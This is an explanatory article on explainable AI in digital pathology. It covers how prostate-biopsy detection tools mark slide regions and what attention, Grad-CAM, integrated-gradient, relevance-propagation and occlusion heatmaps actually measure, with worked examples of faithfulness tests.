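# Explainable AI in digital pathology: does showing why a region was highlighted make clinicians trust the tool?

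## How AI tools highlight regions on a pathology slide

In digital pathology, pathologists examine scans of glass tissue slides on a computer screen instead of viewing the slides through a microscope. Software can analyse these scans too, and many AI tools use an outline, box, dot or wash of colour to mark areas for the pathologist to look at. Explainable AI is research that tries to give users some explanation of why a model produced its output. Its advocates in pathology expect these explanations to help clinicians trust what the software marks. Whether they do, and whether that trust is deserved, depends first on how the tools work and what they show on the screen.

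### From tissue to tiles

A pathologist diagnoses disease by looking at thin slices of tissue. Wang and Odabachian (2026) describe the routine in *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*. Laboratory staff fix the specimen, embed it, slice it and stain the slices, usually with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), dyes that turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. The pathologist then reads the slide at low magnification for the tissue's overall structure and at high magnification for individual cells. If doubt remains, they can order further stains, such as immunohistochemistry, which makes a chosen protein visible.

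Much of the best-documented AI software is for prostate biopsies, where part of the difficulty is finding the cancer. A patient often has 12 to 14 needle cores taken, and the cancer on a slide may measure half a millimetre or less.

A whole-slide image is a digital scan of a complete tissue slide. The scanner photographs the slide in thousands of small frames, usually through a 20× or 40× objective, and stitches them together. The file stores the image at several magnifications so a viewer can zoom without loading all of it, as with an online map. Wang and Odabachian put a typical 20× scan at 1 to 2 gigabytes. At 0.25 micrometres per pixel, the finer resolution that some cleared tools require, one square centimetre of tissue takes up 40,000 by 40,000 pixels, or 1.6 billion.

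That is far more than a neural network can ordinarily process in one pass, so developers cut the image into tiles, small squares often a few hundred pixels wide. With tiles of 256 pixels, the same square centimetre yields about 24,000 of them, each 64 micrometres across, which leaves room for a few dozen cells at most. The network processes the tiles one by one, and a further step combines the results into an output for the slide. (A pathologist who is unsure about a group of cells zooms out to see what surrounds it. A model that handles each tile separately has no such context unless its designers build it in.)

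A region of interest is an area of the slide that bears on the diagnosis, such as a focus of tumour. A highlighted region is an area that a tool marks, which may not be a region of interest. Paige.AI tested its prostate software on 311 slides with cancer. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision summary (copy hosted by Innolitics), the software missed the cancer on nine slides. On eight others, it correctly classed the slide as suspicious but marked the wrong place.

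### Two ways to train a tool

Developers can train a model to highlight visible structures by giving it marked examples. Pathologists outline tumour, click on mitoses (cells in the act of dividing) or label individual tiles, and training adjusts the network until its output matches their marks. Imaging Technology News reported that Dhir and colleagues at UPMC, a hospital system in Pittsburgh, trained an algorithm on images from more than a million parts of stained slides, each labelled by expert pathologists. On 1,600 further slides from 100 patients, the algorithm caught 98% of cancers (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 97% of cancer-free tissue (its specificity).

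These labels take a lot of expert time to produce. But a hospital archive already holds a diagnosis for every slide, and developers can train on that alone, without outlines. The usual technique is multiple instance learning, which treats each slide as a bag of tiles and applies the label to the whole bag. In a simple version for cancer detection, the network scores every tile, and the highest score becomes the slide's score. Training lowers the top score on benign slides, which should contain no cancerous tiles, and raises it on cancer slides, which should contain at least one. After thousands of slides, the network gives high scores to the kinds of tile that occur in cancer slides and not in benign ones, so the tool can highlight these regions even though no one marked them in the training data.

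Paige Prostate belongs to this family, according to *The technology*, a briefing from NICE, the body that assesses health technologies for England. Its training set held 33,543 slide images, each labelled only "benign" or "cancer" based on the pathology report.

A slide's label can come from a genetic test or the patient's later history rather than from what a pathologist saw. The model may then predict something that no one can see in the tissue. Wang and Odabachian list several targets that researchers predict from ordinary H&E slides, including mutations in the genes *EGFR* and *IDH* and microsatellite instability, a fault in DNA repair that affects the choice of treatment. Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023) use the term "sub-visual" information in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*. ArteraAI Prostate, a product for patients already diagnosed with prostate cancer, uses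 labels from patients' later history. According to the FDA, its developers trained it on 1,133 cases of distant metastasis and 931 deaths from the disease.

The type of label used to train a model does not determine whether a pathologist can see the model's target in the tissue. Paige Prostate learned from slide-level labels, but its target is cancer, so a pathologist can check a mark by looking at the tissue under it. A model that predicts a mutation may also highlight a patch of tissue, but a pathologist who examines the patch can identify the cells without being able to see whether they carry the mutation.

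### What the pathologist sees

In 2021, the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, the first AI software it had authorised to identify an area of interest on a prostate biopsy image. The pathologist reads the whole slide and makes a diagnosis before activating the software. If the software classes the slide as suspicious, it places a single mark where the probability of cancer is highest. Otherwise, it displays a message that no area of interest is available. If the software marks a slide that the pathologist had judged to be free of cancer or had deferred, they see a prompt to re-examine it, starting at the mark. They can hide the mark to see the tissue beneath it.

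The decision summary describes the placement of the mark as "a statistical determination" with no link to other clinical assessments such as the Gleason score (the standard grade for prostate cancer, which is based on the pattern of the glands). The software also does not measure or grade the tumour.

Ibex Medical Analytics, an Israeli company, sells the nearest comparable product, Galen Second Read (since renamed Ibex Prostate Detect; Urology Times, 2025). According to the FDA's clearance summary (2025), the software runs in the background on cases a pathologist has already diagnosed as benign and flags slides that may contain cancer. For each flagged slide, the pathologist sees a score for the likelihood of cancer and a heatmap over the suspicious region, which they can fade or turn off. Slides below the threshold get no further output. The pathologist may then accept the flag and change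 the diagnosis, reject it, or decide that the case needs more information. The meaning of a heatmap's colours varies between tools, depending on how the developer computed them.

A pathologist who uses the tool as intended has to decide repeatedly whether to believe a highlighted region, and will have to reject many of them. In a study of 347 cases initially diagnosed as benign, the software correctly left 91.6% of cancer-free slides unflagged. But a case contains several slides, and one false flag is enough to return the case to the pathologist. Counted by case, specificity was 46.9%, so more than half of the patients without cancer had at least one flagged slide.

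Neither product gives a reason for its marks. The outputs in the regulator's documents are a classification, a location and, for Galen, a score. None of these identifies which tissue features raised the score or what would have lowered it. Ibex's European product goes somewhat further. Sectra's *Ibex Prostate*, a listing in an online marketplace for medical imaging software, advertises heatmaps for Gleason grades and for specific findings, including cancer, inflammation, atrophy and perineural invasion (tumour growing along a nerve). These heatmaps show the pathologist how the software classifies a region, but not why it chose that classification.

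ArteraAI Prostate predicts an outcome that nobody can see on the slide, and its listed outputs do not include a marked region. It produces a report for the patient's physician with a risk category for metastasis within ten years (high, intermediate or low) and another for death from prostate cancer. The report also gives an individual percentage for patients in the intermediate and low metastasis categories.

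The makers of both detection tools tested them by comparing how pathologists read slides with and without the software. Sixteen readers using Paige Prostate raised their average sensitivity from 89.5% to 96.8%, counting a decision to defer as a positive, with little change in specificity. Twelve readers using Galen raised their sensitivity from 90.5% to 93.9%, but their specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%. Neither study varied the display, so the results are evidence about the effect of marking regions, but not about the effect of explaining the marks.

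### Why people call a deep network a black box

A developer can read every number stored in a trained deep network and still not see what rule it follows. The network takes in the colour values of a tile's pixels and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce a score. Each layer multiplies and adds the values it receives using its own stored numbers, called parameters. Early layers respond to edges, colour gradients and textures, and deeper ones to the shapes of cells and the arrangement of tissue. Nobody wrote a rule such as "small crowded glands suggest cancer". An optimisation procedure set the millions of parameters to reduce errors on the training slides, and whatever rule the network follows is spread across all of them. Plass and colleagues attribute the network's opacity to this complexity, which prevents a person from following how the variables combine into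 a prediction.

Paige Prostate is deterministic, and its maker has locked the authorised version, so the same image file gives the same result each time. But knowing exactly what the software will output for a slide does not explain why it produces that output.

The gap matters because a network can classify the test slides correctly for a bad reason. During training, it learns any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not the pattern is related to disease. Plass and colleagues cite a melanoma recognition model whose predictions were associated with surgeons' ink marks on the skin. In pathology, the misleading cue may be invisible to a person, such as a trace of which scanner produced the image or which laboratory prepared the slide. Such a model can perform well on the test slides but poorly on slides from elsewhere.

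In a milder case, Paige Prostate wrongly classed 25 of 417 benign slides as suspicious, errors the decision summary attributes to blur, pen marks and other artefacts. A pathologist who looks under the tool's mark and finds ink will easily dismiss it. The mark is harder to judge when the tissue is ambiguous, because it looks the same whether cancerous glands or something irrelevant produced the score.

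### The argument for showing the basis

The remedy that many researchers propose is to show the user what the output rests on. Plass and colleagues want explanations to let the pathologist make an informed decision about whether to rely on the system, above all when the two disagree. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review for a working group of medical-imaging researchers, do not think explainability is always strictly necessary, but they call it "a strong contributor to trust", especially while a tool is new and the stakes are high. Set out step by step, the common argument has four premises:

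1. The display reveals the basis of the output. Whatever the user sees, be it a heatmap, a list of features or a sentence, corresponds to what drove the model's score.
2. The clinician understands the display, and takes from it what it in fact represents.
3. Understanding raises trust: a clinician who grasps why the tool produced its output thinks better of the tool.
4. Raised trust improves decisions, so that the clinician with the explanation makes more correct diagnoses than they would have made without it.

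Suppose a pathologist has called a biopsy benign, but the software flags it and shows a heatmap over a few glands at the edge of the core. If the argument holds, those glands produced the high score, and the pathologist sees why they mattered, perhaps because they are small and crowded. The pathologist would then trust the tool more than they would have with an alert alone, and would correct the wrong diagnosis.

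Researchers can test whether a heatmap reflects how the model works without involving clinicians. To find out whether pathologists understand the display and trust the tool more because of it, researchers have to ask them. To learn whether pathologists' decisions improve, they need cases with a known diagnosis, including some that the software gets wrong.

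## What the colours on a heatmap measure

Two heatmaps with the same colour key can show different quantities. On a pathology slide, a red tile may be one that probably contains tumour, one that made up a large share of a weighted average, or one whose removal would change the result. The colour key can also vary, even within one figure. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a widely used technique for making heatmaps, opens with a photograph of a cat and a dog under several overlays. Red marks the evidence for an animal in some overlays and blue does in others, so the caption explains which is which.

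### Tile probabilities

The most direct heatmap comes from a model that classifies each tile separately. The network gives the tile a score $s_c$ for each class $c$, such as tumour and non-tumour, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

The software then colours the tile by its probability for the class of interest. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier of this kind to divide slides of head and neck cancer into tumour, non-tumour and the border between them. Its developers trained it on 60 slides with outlined tumour and checked it on 15 more. A smoothing step moves each tile's score closer to its neighbours' scores, so even here a tile's colour depends partly on the tissue next to it.

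A bright tile is one that the classifier groups with the tiles that people labelled as tumour. A probability of 0.9 means "right nine times in ten" only if the developers have checked the model's probabilities against real outcomes. With two classes, a low probability of tumour is a high probability of non-tumour, so the map also shows evidence against tumour. With several Gleason grades, a low probability for one grade doesn't show which of the others has the highest probability. The map takes almost no extra computation, because the tool has to classify every tile anyway.

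Multiple instance learning produces the same sort of map when the slide's score is its highest tile score. In that case, the brightest tile determines the slide's score. But *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) cites earlier findings that models built from tile scores are often inaccurate on individual tiles. It proposes a different design, which many slide-level models in pathology now use.

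### Attention weights

In their design, the model combines the tiles first and classifies afterwards. It works in four steps:

1. A network converts each tile $k$ into a list of numbers $h_k$, called an embedding, that summarises its appearance.
2. A small second network computes a raw score from each embedding, and softmax converts the raw scores of all $K$ tiles into attention weights:

$$a_k = \frac{\exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\right)}$$

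3. The model multiplies each embedding by its weight and adds up the results, which gives a single vector for the slide:

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k$$

4. A final classifier receives only $z$ and outputs the prediction.

Training sets the parameters $w$ and $V$ along with the rest of the model. Tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. Because it is nearly linear over much of that range, Ilse and colleagues also offer a gated version, which multiplies the tanh term by a second learned term between 0 and 1. This lets the model learn more complicated rules for assigning weights, but the weights mean the same thing.

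An attention heatmap shows each tile's attention weight, $a_k$. The weights are positive and add up to one, so on a slide with 10,000 tiles the average weight is 0.0001, and the software has to stretch the scale before any colour shows. Some tile will always be the brightest, even on a slide with no cancer, where a probability map could be dark all over.

The weights also have no direction. Suppose the final classifier is linear, so that it multiplies $z$ by a fixed list of numbers $u$ to get the score for cancer. The score is then the sum of $a_k (u \cdot h_k)$ over all tiles. The term $u \cdot h_k$ is positive for a tile that looks cancerous to the model and negative for one that looks benign. Take an imaginary slide with three tiles:

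- Tile A has a weight of 0.5 and a value of +2, and contributes +1.0.
- Tile B has a weight of 0.4 and a value of −2, and contributes −0.8.
- Tile C has a weight of 0.1 and a value of +1, and contributes +0.1.

The slide's score is 0.3, which slightly favours cancer. Regions A and B are almost equally bright on the attention heatmap, although B is the main evidence against the prediction.

Ilse and colleagues were fairly careful, writing that high weights on a positive slide should "ideally" fall on positive tiles and calling the weights a proxy for tile scores. Later users often claim more. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2026) shows a slide of lung squamous cell carcinoma coloured from blue to red by attention, and describes the scores as helping to identify the tiles most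 relevant to the diagnosis. The red area overlaps well with a pathologist's outline of the tumour, but the model's task was to tell squamous cell carcinoma from adenocarcinoma, another lung cancer. The overlap is evidence that the model gave tumour tiles a lot of weight, but it doesn't show which of those tiles favoured which diagnosis.

A bright tile indicates only that the tile made up a large share of the average that the classifier received. Innani and colleagues add that high attention is easier to interpret for positive predictions than for negative ones.

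Transformer models are harder to summarise, because they exchange information between tiles over several layers, and each layer has its own table of attention weights. A common remedy is attention rollout. For each layer $l$, the software averages the layer's parallel attention tables into one table $A^l$, mixes it half and half with the identity matrix $I$ (which stands for information passing through unchanged), and multiplies the layers together:

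$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \left(0.5\,A^l + 0.5\,I\right)$$

In attention rollout, one row of the result gives each tile's share in the slide's summary. Rollout combines only positive weights, so the map doesn't show evidence against the prediction. Both kinds of attention map take very little extra computation because the model already computes the weights when making its prediction. This probably explains much of their popularity.

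### Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM explains the score that a convolutional network gives to a single image, which in pathology is usually a single tile. The network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM estimates how much each pattern matters for a chosen class and then shows where the important patterns occur.

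The software starts from the class score $y^c$, before softmax. It computes the gradient, which is how fast $y^c$ would change if the value at a given position in a feature map rose slightly. Averaging the gradient over all $Z$ positions in feature map $A^k$ gives that map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds them together and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

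$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The heatmap starts as a coarse grid, which software stretches to the size of the image. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14 squares. On a tile 256 micrometres wide, each square would be about 18 micrometres across, so the smooth blobs on the screen look more precise than they are.

In Grad-CAM, ReLU removes the evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues added this step because they wanted to locate objects. Negative areas probably belonged to other objects in the picture, and keeping them made the localisation worse. As a result, a pathologist can't tell whether a dark area lowered the score or had no effect on it. To see which areas support "benign", someone has to run the calculation again for that class.

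Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, asked pathologists to rate five kinds of overlay for a tool that assigns Gleason grades. For each method, they made one overlay per grade, showing the regions that supported that grade. They also averaged over all the classes to make what they called a "general attention overlay", although it contains no attention weights of the kind described above. The per-grade overlays left out any tile whose probability for the grade was below 0.3, so a blank tile could mean a probability near zero or one just under 0.3.

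Grad-CAM++ changes the way the feature maps get their weights. Where Grad-CAM takes a plain average of the gradients, Grad-CAM++ keeps only the positive ones and gives each position its own coefficient, $\alpha_{ij}^{kc}$, which it derives from higher-order gradients:

$$w_k^c = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{kc}\; \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right)$$

This helps when the same kind of object appears several times in one image, as glands or dividing cells may in a pathology tile. If one feature map responds to a large tumour gland and another to a small one, a plain average can give the second map so little weight that the small gland fades from the heatmap. As with Grad-CAM, a bright area means that features around it raised the tile's score for the chosen class.

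Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass for each tile. Selvaraju and colleagues say this typically takes a tenth of the computation that occlusion does, or less, but it still adds up over 24,000 tiles. If the software rescales each tile's map to its own maximum before stitching the tiles together, the strongest feature in a harmless tile will look as bright as the strongest feature in a cancerous one. Grad-CAM is also less dependable in models that pool tiles. Innani and colleagues warn that pooling can weaken or distort the gradients.

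### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Two other methods divide the model's output among its inputs and keep the sign, so the heatmap can show contributions both for and against the prediction.

Integrated gradients deals with a weakness of ordinary gradients, which measure only the effect of a tiny change. If a tile is so plainly cancerous that the score has levelled off, tiny changes make no difference, and the gradient is close to zero even though the tile produced the score. The method therefore starts from an empty input, called the baseline, and moves towards the real one in small steps, computing the gradient at each. It averages these gradients and multiplies the result by the distance between the baseline and the real input. For a slide-level model $f$ with a baseline of zeros, the attribution for the $d$-th number in tile $k$'s embedding is:

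$$\mathrm{IG}(x_{kd}) = x_{kd}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(tX)}{\partial x_{kd}}\,dt$$

Here $X$ holds the embeddings of all the tiles, and $t$ runs from the baseline at 0 to the real slide at 1. The sum of a tile's values determines its colour. Over the whole slide, the attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the slide and the baseline.

Because of that last property, the map's meaning depends on the baseline. A red tile pushed the output up compared with an empty input, and a different baseline can give a different map. When developers apply the method to pixels, they usually use a completely black image as the baseline, according to Manz and colleagues. This is an odd choice for stained tissue. The formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so a nearly black pixel gets almost no attribution however much it matters, and the darkest pixels on an H&E slide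 tend to be in the nuclei. The method is also slow, since every step needs its own forward and backward pass.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output instead. The software treats the model's score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back layer by layer until it reaches the input. Each unit $j$ in a layer divides its relevance among the units $i$ that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

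$$r_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\; r_j^{(l+1)}$$

In an ordinary layer, the contribution $q_{ij}$ is the value of unit $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$. A common variant, the epsilon rule, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. In principle, the total relevance in each layer equals the score being shared out.

The extension to slide-level models, called xMIL-LRP, needs a rule for the step where attention pools the tiles. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed numbers. If $R(z_d)$ is the relevance of the $d$-th number in the slide vector, tile $k$ receives:

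$$R(h_{kd}) = \frac{a_k h_{kd}}{\sum_i a_i h_{id}}\; R(z_d)$$

Summing over $d$ gives the tile's relevance. For the imaginary slide above, the relevances equal the three contributions, +1.0, −0.8 and +0.1. Tile B, which was bright on the attention map, is now blue. A tile also affects the score by taking weight away from other tiles, but the rule leaves this effect out because it treats the weights as fixed.

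Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues compared a signed relevance map with an attention map on a breast cancer slide. Their model predicted a laboratory score for homologous recombination deficiency (HRD), a fault in DNA repair that may identify patients who would benefit from drugs called PARP inhibitors. Doctors use a cut-off of 42, so the researchers trained the model to predict how far the score was above or below 42. On the relevance map, red marked evidence for a score above the cut-off and blue marked evidence for a score below it. Red appeared in part of the tumour and blue in a smaller area elsewhere, with little of either over the rest of the slide. The attention map highlighted much the same structures but did not show which pointed to a higher score and which to a lower one.

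Their calculation covers the pooling step and the final classifier but not the network that produced the embeddings, so the maps can't show which cells mattered within a red tile 128 micrometres wide. Developers can extend the calculation to individual pixels, but Innani and colleagues report that high-fidelity methods, including LRP and integrated gradients, often take hours per slide. They recommend working on embeddings as one way to reduce the computation. LRP takes less computation than integrated gradients, but programmers have to write rules for each type of layer in the model.

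### Occlusion

All the methods so far read numbers from inside the model. Occlusion treats it as a sealed box: cover part of the image, run the model again, and see how far the output moves. Selvaraju and colleagues trace the idea to Zeiler and Fergus, who covered patches of photographs and found that the score for an object usually fell when they hid it. For a slide $X$ and a tile $x_k$, the tile's value on the map is:

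$$f(X) - f(X \text{ without } x_k)$$

A positive value means that the model's output fell when the tile was absent, and a negative value means that it rose. If the software displays the sign, the reader can therefore see evidence against the prediction. The reader can also conclude that the model's output on this slide depends on this region, which this method shows more directly than any other described here.

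The effect of removing part of a tile depends on what fills the gap. A black square looks like nothing in real tissue, so the output may change because of the square itself. Innani and colleagues recommend blurring the region or filling it with texture from neighbouring tissue. The size of the patch also matters, since a large one hides several features at once and a small one gives noisy results. Slide-level models don't need a replacement for a missing tile, because they accept any number of tiles and the software can leave one out.

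Repetition in the tissue can also make a heatmap misleading. If a slide has a hundred nearly identical tumour tiles, removing any one of them hardly changes the output because ninety-nine remain, so the map may be almost dark on a slide full of cancer. A variant that Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues call "Single" runs the model on each tile alone, which would highlight all hundred, but it cannot detect anything that matters only in combination with other tiles. When the output is a class probability, which never falls below zero, the scores from "Single" also have no natural dividing line between evidence for and against the class, so the colours only rank the tiles.

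For the three-tile slide, where the total score was 0.3, the methods give these values:

| Tile | Attention weight | Relevance (LRP) | Fall in score when removed | Score of the tile alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +2 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −2 |
| C | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1 |

Removing tile B raises the score from 0.3 to about 1.8. This is a bigger change than B's relevance of −0.8 would suggest, because the weights of A and C grow until they add up to one again. All four columns are correct calculations on the same model, but tile C is barely visible on three of the maps and reaches half of A's value on the fourth.

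Removing tiles one at a time takes a lot of computation. A slide with 24,000 tiles needs 24,000 runs of 23,999 tiles each, or about 576 million tile embeddings in total, although the software can compute each embedding once and reuse it. Running each tile alone also takes 24,000 runs, but each run processes only one tile. Methods that remove tiles in combinations can capture interactions between tiles, but the computation for the one that Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues discuss grows with the square of the number of tiles, and they consider it infeasible for whole slides.

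The table below shows the most a reader can conclude from a bright area if the calculation reflects how the particular model works. Researchers have to test separately whether it does.

| Method | Quantity shown | Permitted reading of a bright area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tile probability | Classifier's probability for each tile | The model assigns this tile to the class |
| Attention weight | Tile's share of the pooled slide vector | This tile had a large share in the average, for or against |
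| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of feature maps, positive part only | Features around here raised the score for the chosen class |
| Integrated gradients | Signed share of the change from a baseline | This input moved the output up (or down) compared with the baseline |
| LRP, xMIL-LRP | Signed share of the output | The propagation rules credit this input with evidence for (or against) the prediction |
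| Occlusion | Change in output without the region | The output on this slide depends on this region, given what replaced it |

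## Why a highlighted location is not yet an explanation

A pathologist who sees a red patch over a few glands may want to know which area the model focused on, what drove its output, and why that tissue matters medically. A heatmap may show only one of these.

A slide-level model processes every tile, so the tiles it "looked at" are the ones that received the most weight. A tissue feature drove the output if changing that feature would have changed the result. Calculations on the network's parameters could not establish whether the feature is medically important. Crowded glands matter in a prostate biopsy because pathologists have long connected them with cancer.

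### Four standards for an explanation

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to an expert. Innani and colleagues judge explanations by both, which they call fidelity and clinical plausibility, and by stability across stains, scanners and hospitals.

Whether a heatmap looks plausible and whether it shows what the model used are separate questions. If a model based its output on a pen mark beside a tumour, an accurate map would highlight the ink and look absurd to a pathologist, while a map that highlighted the tumour would look sensible but misrepresent the model. According to Innani and colleagues, researchers still evaluate most heatmaps by looking at them, so they mostly measure plausibility. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues warn that this invites confirmation bias, because experts may interpret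 an untested map to fit their expectations.

Causal validity is whether the highlighted feature influences the model's prediction. Testing it requires an intervention, such as hiding the region and rerunning the model. Innani and colleagues distinguish causal validity from fidelity, although their example of a fidelity check also removes the highlighted regions to see whether the prediction gets worse. The two are easier to tell apart if causal validity applies to a single claim, such as "these glands raised the score", and fidelity applies to the whole map, including its dark areas and its ranking of the tiles.

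"Causal" refers only to the model here. Covering some glands in an occlusion test can show that they raised the score, but not that they are a sign of disease or which of their features the model responds to. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, draw a comparison with scurvy. James Lind's eighteenth-century trial gave good evidence that lemons cured it, but nobody knew why boiled juice stopped working, or why limes worked less well, until scientists discovered vitamin C. After a successful occlusion test, a pathologist is in roughly the same position, knowing that something in the region affects the model but not what it is.

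Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, define the fourth term, causability, as how well an explanation helps a human expert to understand causes. They modelled it on usability, which measures how well people can use software, and they judge it for a particular use by whether the expert reaches the intended understanding, how efficiently they get there and how satisfied they are. This makes causability a property of a person, unlike explainability, which they treat as a property of a system. A heatmap that highlights the parts of the input that contributed to a prediction meets their technical definition of explainability even if the pathologist learns nothing from it. They add that measuring causability for a machine's output requires either a causal model to compare the expert's understanding with or some mapping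 between the machine's workings and a human account, and most machine learning has neither.

Innani and colleagues adopt the term "causability" but would measure it by whether pathologists agree with the explanation and whether it matches established criteria such as the Gleason system. By that measure, a map pointing to the edge of the slide or a fold in the tissue has no causability, however faithfully it shows what the model relied on. This is hard to reconcile with Holzinger's definition, since such a map could give a pathologist an excellent understanding of why the model went wrong. Measuring agreement alone would also give a high score to a bad model whose maps happen to look good, so it makes sense to test faithfulness before asking pathologists whether they agree.

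### A worked example

Take another imaginary slide with three tiles, which the model again pools by attention. This time a sigmoid function turns the score into a probability:

$$s = 0.6(-1) + 0.3(4) + 0.1(2) = 0.8, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.8}} = 0.69$$

| Tile | Attention weight | Evidence for tumour | Contribution to the score | Probability of tumour without this tile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
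| 1 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.3 | +4 | +1.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.1 | +2 | +0.2 | 0.66 |

When the software removes tile 1, it rescales the other two weights from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they add up to one. The score becomes 3.5 and the probability rises to 0.97. Removing tile 2 instead lowers the probability to 0.36. If the cut-off is 0.5, this would change the model's answer from tumour to no tumour.

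Tile 1 is the brightest on an attention heatmap, but it lowered the tumour score. Suppose the slide does contain cancer, in tile 2. A pathologist who assumes the brightest tile triggered the alert will examine tile 1, find normal tissue and perhaps dismiss a correct alert.

A better map would direct them to tile 2, but they still wouldn't know what the model responded to there. The value of +4 could come from crowded glands, or from a slight blur that happened to be common in the cancer slides used for training.

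### Testing a map against the model

Researchers can test faithfulness without involving a pathologist. In a deletion test, the software removes the regions that the heatmap ranks highest, a few at a time, and records the model's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should drop quickly. In an insertion test, the software starts with none of the regions and adds the highest-ranked ones first, so the output should rise quickly. Researchers summarize each test in one number, the area under the curve of model output against the proportion of regions removed or added.

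Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues use a version that they call patch flipping. The software sorts a slide's tiles by their heatmap values and divides them into 100 groups. It removes the groups one by one, highest first, and runs the model on whatever remains. Then it starts again with the full slide and removes the lowest group first. If $f(X_m)$ is the model's output after $m$ removals, the area under one curve is:

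$$\mathrm{AUPC} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100} f(X_m)$$

The faithfulness score, called symmetric relevance gain, is the gap between the two curves:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = \mathrm{AUPC}_{\text{lowest first}} - \mathrm{AUPC}_{\text{highest first}}$$

The highest-first curve is a deletion test. In the lowest-first curve, the highest-ranked tiles are removed last, so reading it backwards gives an insertion test. A higher gain means a more faithful map, and a random ranking should have an average gain of about zero.

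The three-tile slide is small enough to do by hand:

| Order of removal | All tiles present | One removed | Two removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention, highest first | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Attention, lowest first | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Contribution, highest first | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Contribution, lowest first | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Averaged over the last two columns, the gap is −0.46 for attention and +0.66 for the signed contributions. On this slide, the attention map does worse than a random ranking would on average. But the test uses only the order of the tiles, so a map that gave tile 2 a value of 100 and tile 3 a value of 99 would score just as well as the true contributions of 1.2 and 0.2. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future tests check whether the size of a value matches the tile's actual influence.

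A more basic test is the randomisation check, which shows whether the heatmap depends on what the model has learned. The researcher replaces the network's trained parameters with random numbers, often one layer at a time, and makes the heatmap again. This removes what the network learned, so the map should change. If it hardly changes, it was mostly showing the image itself. This can easily happen with a method that traces edges, because the outlines of glands and nuclei are in the image whatever the network has learned, and a map that follows them looks plausible to a pathologist. Innani and colleagues recommend checks of this kind for Grad-CAM and note that the simplest gradient maps often emphasise edges over the form of the tissue. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, because a map that changes may still be unfaithful to the model.

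### Attention maps under test

Attention fails on the invented slide, but that doesn't show how often it fails in practice. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ran patch flipping on ten datasets. Four were for classification: finding tumour in lymph nodes, telling two types of lung cancer apart, detecting human papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck cancer, and predicting mutations in the gene *TP53* in lung cancer. Two were for predicting a number, either gene activity or the HRD score (the measure of faulty DNA repair described earlier). The other four were for predicting patients' survival risk in breast, brain, kidney and bowel cancer.

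For each dataset, they combined two tile-embedding networks with three ways of pooling the tiles: plain attention, a transformer, and Mamba, a newer design for long sequences. This gave 60 settings in total. In each, they made six kinds of heatmap for every test slide and compared them with a random ranking.

Three methods did consistently well. Out of seven places, counting the random ranking, "Single" (which runs the model on each tile alone) had an average rank of 1.8, LRP 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. Attention and two simple gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9. Attention did worse than the leading three by margins the researchers class as strong, and overall it fell in the same group as the random ranking. A simpler method ranked above LRP, which counts in the study's favour because some of the same researchers had developed the slide-level version of LRP.

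However, attention was more competitive in classification than in other tasks. In two of the six settings for lymph node tumours, it did not differ significantly from integrated gradients. Detecting these tumours is also the task closest to what Paige Prostate and Galen do. When the question is whether tumour is present, most of the attention weight probably goes to tiles that favour "yes", so it matters less that the weights don't show whether a tile counts for or against the answer. Attention maps look least trustworthy for predicting gene activity and survival, which pathologists are also least able to check by eye.

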